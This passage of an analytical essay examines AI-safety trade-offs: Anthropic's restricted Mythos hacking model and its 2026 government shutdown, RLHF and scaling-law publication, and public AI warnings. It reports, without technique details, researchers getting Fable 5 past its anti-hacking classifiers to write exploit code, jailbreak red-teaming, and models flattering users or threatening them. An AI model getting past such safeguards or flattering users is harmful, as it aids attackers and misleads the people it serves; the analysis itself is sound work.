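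The wider effects are harder to trace to Mythos. Epoch AI, a research group, found that 21 major software organizations disclosed more than 3.5 times as many serious flaws in June as in any month before the announcement, though part of the rise may have come from greater interest in looking for them. The total across all software kept climbing and peaked at 5,461 in a single week of October, according to Ward (2026) in *A cyber-storm watch went out last month, and almost nobody reported it*.

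Hurried patching may have done serious damage in November. Within six days, disruptions hit Microsoft, American air traffic, several banks and the National Security Agency's classified network. McAfee (2026), in *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington*, relays a report that bank executives and the agency blamed attempts to fix weaknesses that AI models had found. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’*, reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio denied that the country was under systemic attack. If the report about patching is right, counts of patched flaws leave out serious harm that the patching caused. But that report came from three anonymous sources, and it doesn't show that Mythos had found the weaknesses.

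Despite these gaps, the evidence is far better than it was for GPT-2. A government institute tested both Mythos and its main rival, and outside firms and maintainers confirmed thousands of flaws. Anthropic's forecast was also precise enough that it could be proved wrong, unlike OpenAI's undated forecasts in 2019.

We still can't tell whether Glasswing prevented any serious attacks. The most useful evidence would be a record of when the partners fixed their 10,000 flaws, how quickly their customers installed the patches, and whether attackers later tried to use the same flaws.

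### The shutdown in June

On June 9 Anthropic released one new model in two versions. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards included classifiers that block requests for help with hacking. Anthropic set the classifiers to also block many harmless requests, so that someone who got slightly past them still wouldn't reach the dangerous abilities. Eighteen days earlier, it had written that no company had safeguards strong enough to release such a model. In the month before the launch, it had doubled the staff working on the problem.

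Three days after the release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the country. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. In the spring, the White House had already reportedly urged Anthropic not to give more organizations access to Mythos.

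The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own Opus 4.8 all found the same flaws when given the same tasks. It also says that every model the company tried could write the same attack code, including Haiku 4.5, a small model from its previous generation. If so, the Amazon technique gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic ran these tests itself while trying to get the order lifted, but outsiders with access to the Amazon report could repeat them.

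Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026) reports that officials were also concerned that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5. These tests don't address that concern. Such access would have been a failure to keep Mythos 5 restricted, and better safeguards on Fable wouldn't have helped.

Some observers thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself. The security researcher Peter Girnus said that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it eventually (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Anthropic said that no leading company could release a model if the government recalled models over such narrow findings.

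On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organizations, reportedly more than 100. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, though the classifier also interrupts ordinary programming work more often. The company promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes this promise as part of a fragile truce.

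The order cut off vetted defenders' access to Mythos 5 for at least two weeks because of a weakness in the version meant for everyone else. Partners outside the United States lost access for longer, and Anthropic was still working to restore it at the end of June. The damage was probably limited, because the order did not apply to Anthropic's older models.

### Restriction or safeguards

For the first sixteen days after the announcement, the restriction kept the public from using a model like Mythos. After OpenAI released GPT-5.5, restricting Mythos helped only to the extent that Mythos was better than GPT-5.5 or OpenAI's safeguards held. From June 9, except during the shutdown, anyone could use the model underlying Mythos 5 by using Fable 5, which added Anthropic's safeguards.

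Sixteen days is much less than the roughly 57 days a typical company needs to install a patch. Restriction alone therefore can't have protected most software long enough, except where Anthropic or its partners had found the flaws well before the announcement. While maintainers worked through the backlog, safeguards on the public models probably did more than restriction to keep these abilities from attackers.

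The evidence that the safeguards worked comes mostly from attempts to break them. Before the launch, Anthropic, the American and British governments and several private organizations spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable 5's protections. By June 30 nobody had found a universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities at once. Anthropic expects someone eventually will. Weeks after releasing Mythos 5.2 (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*), it announced a pause on general releases, which suggests that it didn't think its filters were ready for stronger models.

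Restricting Mythos did give Anthropic time to build those safeguards. Nine weeks passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5, and the company spent part of them strengthening the classifiers. It could have had the same nine weeks by keeping Mythos to itself, but then Mozilla and the other partners couldn't have used it to fix anything.

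## Publishing research that also made models more useful

In January 2020, less than three months after finishing its cautious release of GPT-2, OpenAI published a paper on how to plan much larger language models. A company that withholds a model can still help its competitors a good deal by publishing its methods. Most of the argument about such publications concerns RLHF and the scaling laws, which are measured patterns in how a model's error falls as its size, data and training compute grow. People who gave safety as a reason for their work developed much of both, and Dario Amodei is an author of the main paper on each.

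### How RLHF works

Reinforcement learning trains a program by giving it a score, called a reward, for what it does. That suits games that keep score, but it isn't clear how to write a formula that rewards a robot for scrambling an egg. If programmers reward something easier to measure, the program may score well without doing what they wanted. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, linked this problem to worries about AI pursuing the wrong objectives. They tried to learn the reward from people's judgements instead, by repeating three steps:

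1. The program acts in a simulated world, and a person picks the better of two short clips of its behavior.
2. A second program, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the kind of clip people pick.
3. The first program practices until its behavior scores well with the reward model, which produces new clips to compare.

If the reward model gives clip A a score of a and clip B a score of b, it predicts that a person will pick A with probability

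eᵃ ÷ (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Scores of 2 for A and 1 for B, for example, mean a 73% chance that the person picks A. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit people's choices.

The reward model saves people a lot of time, because it can score far more behavior than anyone could watch. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the program did. With 700 comparisons, simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true score. With 5,500 comparisons, results on Atari games were mixed. One simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

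Christiano and colleagues also reported an early failure. When all the feedback came at the start of training, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the rallies went on forever.

OpenAI later applied the method to GPT-3, as *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes. The company hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model. Finally, it trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. OpenAI called the result InstructGPT.

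The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of an equally large GPT-3 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included examples of what to do. They even preferred the answers of a version of InstructGPT with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. On tasks such as summarizing, where the answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3's. The final stage of training InstructGPT used less than 2% as much computing as training GPT-3.

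Ouyang and colleagues concluded that RLHF did more to make a model helpful than a hundredfold increase in size. That finding was useful both for alignment, the effort to get AI to do what people intend, and for companies selling language models. The resulting model, InstructGPT, was still unsafe in some ways. It usually obeyed harmful instructions, and when asked to be toxic it was much more toxic than GPT-3.

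### What the scaling laws told a builder

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many models of different sizes and measured how badly each predicted the next piece of text. The error fell smoothly as size, data and compute grew, and some of the trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude. With compute spent in the best way,

error ∝ compute^(−0.05)

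so ten times the compute cuts the error by about 11%. That sounds small, but it told a developer roughly what a very expensive training run would achieve before anyone paid for it. The developer could train cheap models first and extend the line.

The paper also found that the number of layers and other details of a model's shape hardly affected performance within a wide range. It recommended that someone with ten times the compute make the model about five times larger and use only about twice as much data.

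OpenAI's advice on data was wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, so a developer with ten times the compute should make each about 3.2 times as large. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, beat DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher with the same compute and four times the data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the error to extrapolating from the early part of training, which favored models that were too large. Developers who followed OpenAI's advice probably wasted some of their compute for two years, but its main message, that larger training runs would keep producing better models, was right.

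Others had found such regularities before OpenAI. Hestness and colleagues reported them across several uses of deep learning in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). Four months before OpenAI's paper, Rosenfeld and colleagues showed how to predict error from model size and data together in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019). Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged similar earlier work. So the general finding would have been public without OpenAI's paper. OpenAI added precise trends for the transformer, which AI labs were about to scale up, and explained how to use them.

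It is harder to tell how much publishing the scaling laws sped up other companies. The profile *Dario Amodei* credits the laws with giving technology companies the confidence to invest previously unthinkable sums. But *Just Pivot to AI* says that only ChatGPT convinced Meta's researchers, and Hao gives a similar account of Google's leaders. If investors mostly ignored the paper for nearly three years, it can't have started the spending race by itself. The laws may still have mattered within OpenAI, where Amodei's team used them to argue for GPT-3, but OpenAI didn't need to publish them for that.

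### Whether alignment needed RLHF

Paul Christiano, the lead author of the 2017 paper, left OpenAI in early 2021. In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out, he defended his work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He was judging his own record partly in hindsight, so the essay isn't a forecast like OpenAI's 2019 warnings. But he states his premises clearly enough to check some of them.

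Christiano's main premise was that researchers have to build the simple solution before they can work on the hard problems. Before 2017, most of the machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought that training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they weren't interested in how it might go wrong. He expected it to go wrong eventually, because people can't reliably judge the work of a system much more capable than themselves. He hoped to fix this with methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Those methods are built from the same parts as RLHF.

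He considered the objection that RLHF hides problems by training models to do what looks good. He answered that researchers can still train models without RLHF, and that studying a model trained to please its overseers is a realistic way to learn how overseers get fooled.

That answer has held up well. InstructGPT showed early signs of the problem. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it accepted the premise and offered several theories. It also hedged too much, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected this was because they had told contractors to reward humility. Flattery arises the same way. If people rate agreeable answers highly, the reward model learns to give agreement high scores. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it praised users excessively, and said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed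 to this. Researchers have since studied flattery in detail, which would have been much harder before anyone trained models on human approval.

Developers still used RLHF for alignment in 2025 and 2026, but they had added to it. AI models now do much of the rating, often by following written principles. Christiano had hoped that AI would help people judge models' outputs. Developers also train models on mathematics and programming tasks that a computer can check.

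His premise was broadly right, but he was wrong about the timing. He wrote in the comments that he had expected debate and similar methods to give interesting results with a fairly small version of GPT-3, and had been off by a factor of about 100 in size. He called this the most compelling argument that his work had little impact, because he could have waited for someone else to do RLHF and worked on other things in the meantime. Nobody can test whether RLHF was necessary, because nobody knows what alignment researchers would have done without it.

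### The $10 billion estimate

Christiano also argued that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now." He thought that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that other tricks could fix many of the obvious problems.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, was baffled by this so soon after ChatGPT's success. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. His best guess was that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value. He attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF.

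Christiano replied that the chat interface mattered much more. Ordinary people could use ChatGPT directly, while earlier models were mostly for programmers, and the public hadn't noticed how good those models had become. He thought a chatbot trained only to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect. Another commenter also attributed the excitement to the product being free and easy to use.

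The commenters tried to settle this by comparing two earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-003 with RLHF and text-davinci-002 without a reward model, and Christiano had seen only modest differences between them. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF, because the older model had learned from answers that human reviewers rated highly, which some people count as a form of RLHF, and the newer one may have had other improvements. Text-davinci-003 also came out only days before ChatGPT, so there was little time to see how the public would respond to it.

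The InstructGPT paper, which Christiano co-wrote, has a better comparison. Contractors preferred the full InstructGPT about 73% of the time over a model of the same size trained only to imitate human answers. That is a sizable difference, though preferring a model in a test isn't the same as buying it. The contractors also preferred the imitation-trained model to GPT-3, so a useful product was possible without RLHF. This counts against a popular version of the criticism, which henryaj gives in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, that without RLHF, models just parrot plausible words.

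A few weeks after the essay, Microsoft released a Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, that insulted and threatened some users. Habryka called the chatbot "economically unviable" and took it as evidence for his side, because it seemed to have been trained without RLHF, though this was an outsider's guess. Others replied that Microsoft had trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF didn't.

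One commenter suggested that RLHF adds only a little to a model's good answers but does more to prevent terrible ones, and that companies decide whether to release a product largely based on the terrible ones. This fits Google's decision to hold back its chatbots in 2022 for fear of embarrassing mistakes. If the commenter is right, ChatGPT needed both RLHF and the interface. Suppose its success was worth $10 billion and it would have failed if either had been missing. Removing RLHF would then have cost the whole $10 billion, and so would removing the interface, so there is no good way to divide the value between them. In that case, Christiano could be right about the interface but wrong about RLHF.

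Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about the size of the effect than it had seemed. Habryka put total AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so $10 billion was a 2 to 5% increase. Christiano said he could probably accept that.

| | If OpenAI hadn't released ChatGPT, very powerful AI would arrive later by |
|---|---|
| Christiano | 1–4 weeks |
| Habryka | 8–16 weeks |

Habryka's figure was higher partly because he thought this money would go more directly towards very powerful AI than most AI investment does. Both ranges are guesses about ChatGPT as a whole. Christiano later added that all his work on RLHF and early language models had perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

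Since then, nearly every major chatbot company has adopted some form of training on human preferences, which is hard to explain if it barely helps. Spending has also grown far beyond its 2023 level. In 2025 Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta together put well over $300 billion into capital projects, much of it for AI. If ChatGPT prompted even a small part of that spending, $10 billion was too low. But none of this shows what imitation alone would have earned, so the verdict on this premise is *cannot be told*, with the evidence leaning against Christiano. A company could settle much of the question by publishing a trial in which paying customers used two versions of one model, trained with and without RLHF.

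Habryka also said that for two years before ChatGPT, he had argued that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling AI. That would be an impressive prediction, but he was writing from memory and said he might have some details wrong. Some of those arguments took place online, so the original comments could confirm his account.

### Who else would have done it

Christiano thought someone was bound to develop RLHF once it became commercially important. The idea wasn't new in 2017. Christiano and colleagues listed earlier experiments with human ratings and described their contribution as making the method work with modern deep learning. Christiano believed that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and that Schulman would "pretty obviously" have done RLHF or something equally good anyway.

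Habryka answered that between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, no other capabilities lab had set up its own RLHF system except Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. He didn't count Schulman as independent either, because Schulman cared about safety and might have dropped the work if persuaded that it would speed up AI.

Habryka overlooked DeepMind, which in September 2022 described Sparrow, a chatbot it had trained with RLHF. But DeepMind isn't the independent example he wanted, because its researchers had co-written the 2017 paper, and Geoffrey Irving, who worked on Sparrow, had earlier led OpenAI's work on RLHF for language models. Companies that adopted RLHF after ChatGPT don't count either, since by then everyone could see that it worked. Someone would almost certainly have done it eventually, and nobody in the exchange really disputed that. The important question is when, which can't be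 tested.

Habryka objected that, as he remembered it, people who worked on RLHF used to defend it inconsistently, saying both that their work was important because others might not do it and that it did no harm because others would. Christiano answered that doing it early was valuable for research, when it had little commercial value. His answer is consistent, but it depends on alignment researchers having made good use of the extra years, and the methods he most wanted to try next didn't work until models were much larger.

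Christiano thought the best case against him was that people motivated by safety had helped to train large language models in the first place, which he considered more harmful than RLHF. But RLHF was itself part of the motivation for those models. Amodei told Hao in 2019 that he wanted a language model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences", so that people could give it feedback. RLHF was therefore one of the reasons for building GPT-2, and an estimate that counts only what it added to the finished chatbot leaves this out.

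### Progress now or a jump later

Christiano's last premise was that holding back RLHF would only have delayed progress and made it more abrupt. He thought people would have kept underestimating language models as the models improved, then rushed to catch up once somebody revealed what they could do. He preferred that the first AI able to transform society cost $10 billion to train rather than $1 billion. If the most anyone could spend on a training run were $100 billion, spending could still jump a hundredfold from $1 billion but only tenfold from $10 billion.

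He also believed that most useful safety work would happen once researchers had systems close to the dangerous kind. If so, losing a month in 2018, when few people were working on safety, would set back safety work much less than losing a month shortly before dangerous systems arrived.

But this assumes that the limit on spending doesn't change. If ChatGPT attracted investors who would otherwise have stayed away, it raised the limit too, and early progress adds to later progress instead of replacing it. Habryka similarly worried that Google and Microsoft would be less careful than the existing labs, and that regulation would be harder to pass with both of them committed to AI. Another commenter expected regulation to become easier, because large companies often welcome rules that hurt smaller competitors, and sudden advances might alarm the public.

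The premise also fits badly with the others. If imitation worked nearly as well as RLHF, holding back RLHF wouldn't have hidden much. If another lab was about to develop RLHF, the delay would have been too short to build up a large jump. Christiano can still use the premise as a fallback, since it matters most if he was wrong about the profits. But it can't be tested, because that would require observing a history in which nobody used RLHF, all the way to very powerful AI.

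### Keeping research secret

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, chose the opposite policy. *2018 update* (2018) announced that MIRI would keep most of its results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit for safety. *2018 in review* (2019) describes this as MIRI's policy for research overall.

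MIRI was trying to understand basic concepts, such as what it means to aim an AI at a goal, and couldn't tell where the answers might lead. It said they might resemble interval arithmetic, a way of keeping track of rounding errors that makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, in which case they would be safe to publish. They might instead resemble probability theory, which was central to the discovery of modern machine learning, although few people could have foreseen that. MIRI also reported that its researchers had been avoiding promising ideas for fear of their consequences, and thought more freely when they knew their ideas would stay private.

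The secrecy policy probably prevented little. At the end of 2020, MIRI said that the research it had been protecting had largely failed, and the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* announced a shift towards policy and public outreach. AI advanced by scaling up deep learning, which didn't depend on MIRI's ideas. MIRI had written in 2018 that secrecy would matter less if existing methods were already close to very powerful AI. Even so, the failed alignment research might have contained something useful for capabilities, which only MIRI could check.

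Secrecy also kept outsiders from correcting the work, building on it, or learning from its failure. This harm is as hard to measure as the benefit. Other researchers could judge both if MIRI published its old notes, provided that is now safe.

Connor Leahy, the student who decided against releasing his copy of GPT-2, later co-founded the AI safety company Conjecture. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) set rules for handling information that might speed up AI development, sorting projects by who could know about them. Christiano and Yudkowsky both gave feedback on it, so Christiano didn't defend RLHF out of a belief that everyone should publish everything. Outsiders can't tell whether Conjecture's rules kept anything important from other developers.

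A policy like MIRI's would have had less effect at OpenAI than critics of publication might hope. RLHF had its largest commercial effect through ChatGPT, and OpenAI, which helped develop the method, could have used it there without publishing it. Secrecy might have slowed OpenAI's competitors, but researchers who change jobs can take ideas with them. Hao reports that soon after Irving moved to DeepMind in October 2019, he circulated a memo from OpenAI arguing for larger language models, three months before the scaling-laws paper came out.

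## Warning the public about what AI can do

A warning about AI can help people who want to build it, even if it contains no technical details, because anyone who says AI may soon be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe is also saying that it may soon be very powerful. A public warning can alert voters and governments, who may demand more care, but it can also convince investors, founders and governments that the technology is worth racing for. The case for racing is easier to absorb. A minister who hears that AI could decide a war doesn't need to understand how AI might escape human control to conclude that their country should have it first.

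### The fear of attracting builders

Some people in AI safety saw this danger early. A LessWrong user pointed out in *is increasing everyone's appreciation of the risk of AI a good idea* that governments didn't yet have large teams working on AI, and worried that news of AI's dangers might start an arms race. Another forum user argued in *AGI and Mainstream Culture* that a race would start sooner if people took powerful AI seriously instead of associating it with the Terminator films, but wasn't sure, because being taken seriously would also bring safety research more talent and government money.

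One reply to the first post was that far more people already cared about AI than about its risks, so a warning would mostly raise awareness of the risks. But who those people are matters more than how many there are, because a single rich investor can get a new lab started, as Thiel did with DeepMind, while a law needs support from many voters and politicians.

Karnofsky worried about a different backfire. He wrote in Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that publicizing the risks could lead to exaggerated news stories and premature regulation. AI researchers who opposed such regulation might then become hostile to any discussion of the risks.

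Issawiki's *Unintended consequences of AI safety advocacy argument against AI safety* records a remark by the physicist Michael Nielsen that many of the most talented people he knew who were building AGI had become interested in it partly because of safety arguments. He thought this had probably sped up AGI without doing much to make it safe.

On February 3, 2023, Altman wrote in a post that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind get funding and being "critical in the decision to start openai". Smoking Robot's *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted* (2023) reproduces the post.

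Altman may have been teasing a man who thought companies like his would kill everyone, and nobody can test his claim of "more than anyone else". But his smaller claims fit what we know about how DeepMind met Thiel and why OpenAI's founders feared Google. DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, a New York Times profile of Yudkowsky, adds that employees of top AI companies routinely tell the reporter that Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction inspired their choice of career. The prediction that warnings would attract builders therefore held up for the early ones, which reached a small technical audience. They also attracted many of the people who work on AI safety.

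### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

The Future of Life Institute wrote in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that its "central hope" was for the racing companies to pause and agree on how to proceed more safely. It believed the labs would also like a pause but felt unable to stop alone. Six months later, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, said in Albergotti's *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* (2023) that he had never expected an immediate pause. He had mainly wanted to make people feel safe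 discussing whether to slow down.

Some evidence from the time supports that claim, although it sounds like someone lowering the target afterwards. Nine days after the letter came out, Akhil (2023) asked readers of the *Future of Life Institute Newsletter* how likely labs under commercial and geopolitical pressure were to pause, and whether anyone could put the genie back in the bottle.

Critics said the letter would feed the hype about AI and that a pause would let other countries catch up. The institute replied that six months was too short for them to catch up.

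| Hope or prediction | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The labs will pause and coordinate | No leading lab paused | Failed |
| The letter will open a debate that reaches governments | Senate hearings, a US executive order and an international summit followed within eight months | Held up as a forecast; the letter's share of the credit cannot be told |
| The letter will feed the hype | Investment in AI grew | Cannot be told |
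| A pause will let other countries catch up | Nobody tested it | Cannot be told |

A year after the letter, Aguirre (2024) wrote for the institute in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had, if anything, sped up. He welcomed President Biden's executive order, the British summit and the EU's AI Act. The letter can't have started the AI Act, because companies were already lobbying over a draft when the letter came out. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The letter's most direct effect on policy may have been at UNESCO, which, according to the institute, used it to urge governments to move faster on the agency's AI ethics principles.

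Musk started his own AI company, xAI, the same month, but the letter didn't cause this, so it isn't proof that the letter backfired. AFP's *Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company* (2023) reports that a Nevada business filing dates the company to March 9, 13 days before the letter. Mowshowitz had already written, in *AI 2*, that Musk considered ChatGPT "too woke" and wanted a new lab to compete with it.

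Musk's behavior makes his signature on the pause letter hard to take at face value. In July 2023 he announced xAI, with a team drawn largely from Google and DeepMind. Hoffman, by then a co-founder of another AI company, said he looked "a little bit askance" at signing a pause while speeding up one's own work (Metz and McBride, 2023, *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft*). At the 2026 trial, OpenAI's side asked Musk why he hadn't disclosed his plans when he signed. He answered that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" (Lopatto and Robertson, 2026).

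xAI still supports the broader worry about builders. Musk had feared AI for years, and for the second time he responded by founding a lab. In 2023, though, he was reacting to a product.

The letter probably did more to alert politicians than to encourage AI builders. Tegmark could point to politicians who suddenly felt comfortable raising the subject, but nobody has identified a lab or investor that acted because of it. This judgement deserves only modest confidence, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 were influencing politicians and builders at the same time, and investors rarely publish their reasons.

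### The extinction statement and the summits

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety announced a one-sentence statement in *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people in the field signed it, according to Roose (2023) in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*. They included the AI pioneers Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The organizers explained in *Statement on AI Extinction* that they hoped to make extinction from AI a respectable subject for political debate.

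About a week after the statement, the British government announced the first AI Safety Summit, and that November 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, promising to cooperate on safe AI. But Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had met the same three company heads six days before the statement, so his government may already have been planning a summit. The statement made it easier for Sunak to defend his attention to AI safety, but nobody can tell whether he needed the help.

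The enthusiasm had faded by February 2025, when the series, now called the AI Action Summit, met in Paris and the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that officials and companies use talk of an arms race to resist regulation at home and to reduce international agreements to unenforceable statements of principle. In November 2024, a US congressional commission on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

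*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes three dangers of such a race. The United States might lose it. Fear of a shifting balance of power, along with automated nuclear decisions, might make war more likely. Humanity might also lose control of AI, which the paper describes as the least familiar of the three dangers. A government that expects to win might accept the first two, but winning would not prevent a loss of control.

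The one-sentence 2023 statement can't have started the competitive view of AI, because *Mutually Assured Deregulation* traces the rise of that view to 2022. The statement may have strengthened it by listing AI alongside nuclear war, since governments had raced to build nuclear weapons, but whether it did is unknown.

The timing and subject of the summit make it fairly clear that in 2023 the statement did much more to alert governments than to encourage them to race. Its longer-term effect is much less certain. By September 2025 "doomer" had become an insult in Washington, according to the Times profile of Yudkowsky. That resembles the hostility Karnofsky had predicted, though it came more from politicians than from researchers. A change of president may also explain more of it than anything the signatories did.

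### What polls can separate

Tegmark told Albergotti in September 2023 that a new poll showed two-thirds of Americans wanted "some kind of pause". Tegmark was campaigning for one and didn't give the question's wording. The wording matters because people who have just read about experts' fears will probably support a pause more readily than people who have just read about new medicines.

Polls that repeat a question in the same words are better evidence of change. The Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both.

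| Date of survey | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 38% |
| August 2023 | 52% |
| June 2025 | 50% |

Concern rose by 14 percentage points in the eight months that included both the pause letter and the extinction statement. But in those months millions of people tried ChatGPT for the first time, OpenAI released GPT-4, and Microsoft's Sydney chatbot threatened users. The poll can't show which of these alarmed people. Its question was also about AI in daily life, so someone worried about their job or their children's homework would count as concerned even if they had never heard that AI might cause extinction. An experiment could isolate the effect of a warning by showing the extinction statement to half of a random sample and then asking everyone the same questions.

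For builders, the effect of warnings is easier to separate from the effect of products, because the dates can be compared. Google announced its answer to ChatGPT about six weeks before the pause letter, so the chatbot race was already under way when the letter appeared. In *AI 16*, Mowshowitz quotes Altman saying in 2023 that he lost the most sleep over the idea that "we already have done something really bad by launching ChatGPT". Mowshowitz thought the worry made most sense if the mistake was getting everyone excited about AI.

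The public warnings of 2023 probably added little to the race, because by then anyone with money to invest could try the technology themselves. DeepMind's first investors had no such product to try, which is why Yudkowsky's warnings could influence builders so much more in 2010.

### The response to Mythos

On April 7, 2026, the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and its hacking abilities, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell briefed the heads of five major banks on the model. Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* describes the meeting as private. The officials wanted to make sure the banks were protecting their systems against Mythos and similar models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026).

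The meeting was perhaps less dramatic than that headline suggests. White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said the bankers were in town for other meetings and Bessent had brought them over to the Treasury (Claims Journal, *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say*, 2026). But a Treasury secretary and a Fed chair rarely brief banks together about one company's software.

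Anthropic had already been discussing the model with the government, and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell thought the meeting "undoubtedly" reflected those talks. If so, the meeting resulted largely from a private warning, which Anthropic could have given without telling rivals and hackers what was now possible. But a private warning would not have reached voters or the many smaller companies that also run vulnerable software.

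The White House was set on speeding up AI in 2025 but later became more interventionist. The June order that led to the shutdown and Anthropic's promise to give officials earlier access to new models, so they can review them before public release, were both part of this change. By July 1 Trump had signed an executive order on AI, according to a headline in the institute's newsletter, and bills in Congress followed.

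We can't credit the April announcement with all of this, because the immediate cause of the June order was Amazon's report on Fable 5. The order is also not clear evidence of caution, because it applied only to foreigners. The government may be treating AI as a danger, as a national asset to guard, or as both, and the announcement can encourage either view.

There's less evidence that the announcement encouraged builders. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 only sixteen days later, too soon for the announcement to have prompted the work. The announcement may have led governments or criminal groups to start or expand their own efforts, but they would have little reason to say so.

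In the first weeks, the announcement clearly did more to alert officials to the danger than to encourage racing. We can be more confident of this than of any conclusion about the 2023 warnings, because officials briefed the banks about this model on the day of the announcement. Over a longer period the verdict is *cannot be told*, though records of when and why rival labs and governments began work on similar models could change that.

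### The charge that warnings are marketing

Critics have dismissed many of these warnings as advertising, since a company that calls its product dangerous is also calling it powerful. Critics made this charge about GPT-2, and Schneier made a version of it about Mythos. A warning could attract money whether or not the company meant it as advertising.

The charge fits the motives behind some warnings much better than others. Future of Life Institute staff wrote the pause letter after consulting Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, among others, and a pause would have cost the leading labs money. Company heads who signed the extinction statement gave up almost nothing, because it didn't commit them to doing anything. Their signatures are therefore weaker evidence of sincerity than those of Bengio and Hinton, who weren't running AI companies.

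Mythos is a mixed case. Anthropic gave up general sales of the model for two months, and a government institute confirmed that it was unusually good at hacking, so the warning wasn't empty. But the company also got enormous publicity shortly before it filed to sell shares.

The Future of Life Institute answered the charge of hype by pointing out that AI systems already rivaled people at many tasks and that many leading scientists thought much stronger systems were achievable. This is a good reply to someone who thinks the danger is imaginary. It doesn't address the worry that warnings inspire people to build AI, because true and sincere warnings may be the most likely to do so. Yudkowsky, for example, interested future lab founders in AGI, and there's no reason to think he was trying to sell anything.

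## Compute thresholds as a measure of risk

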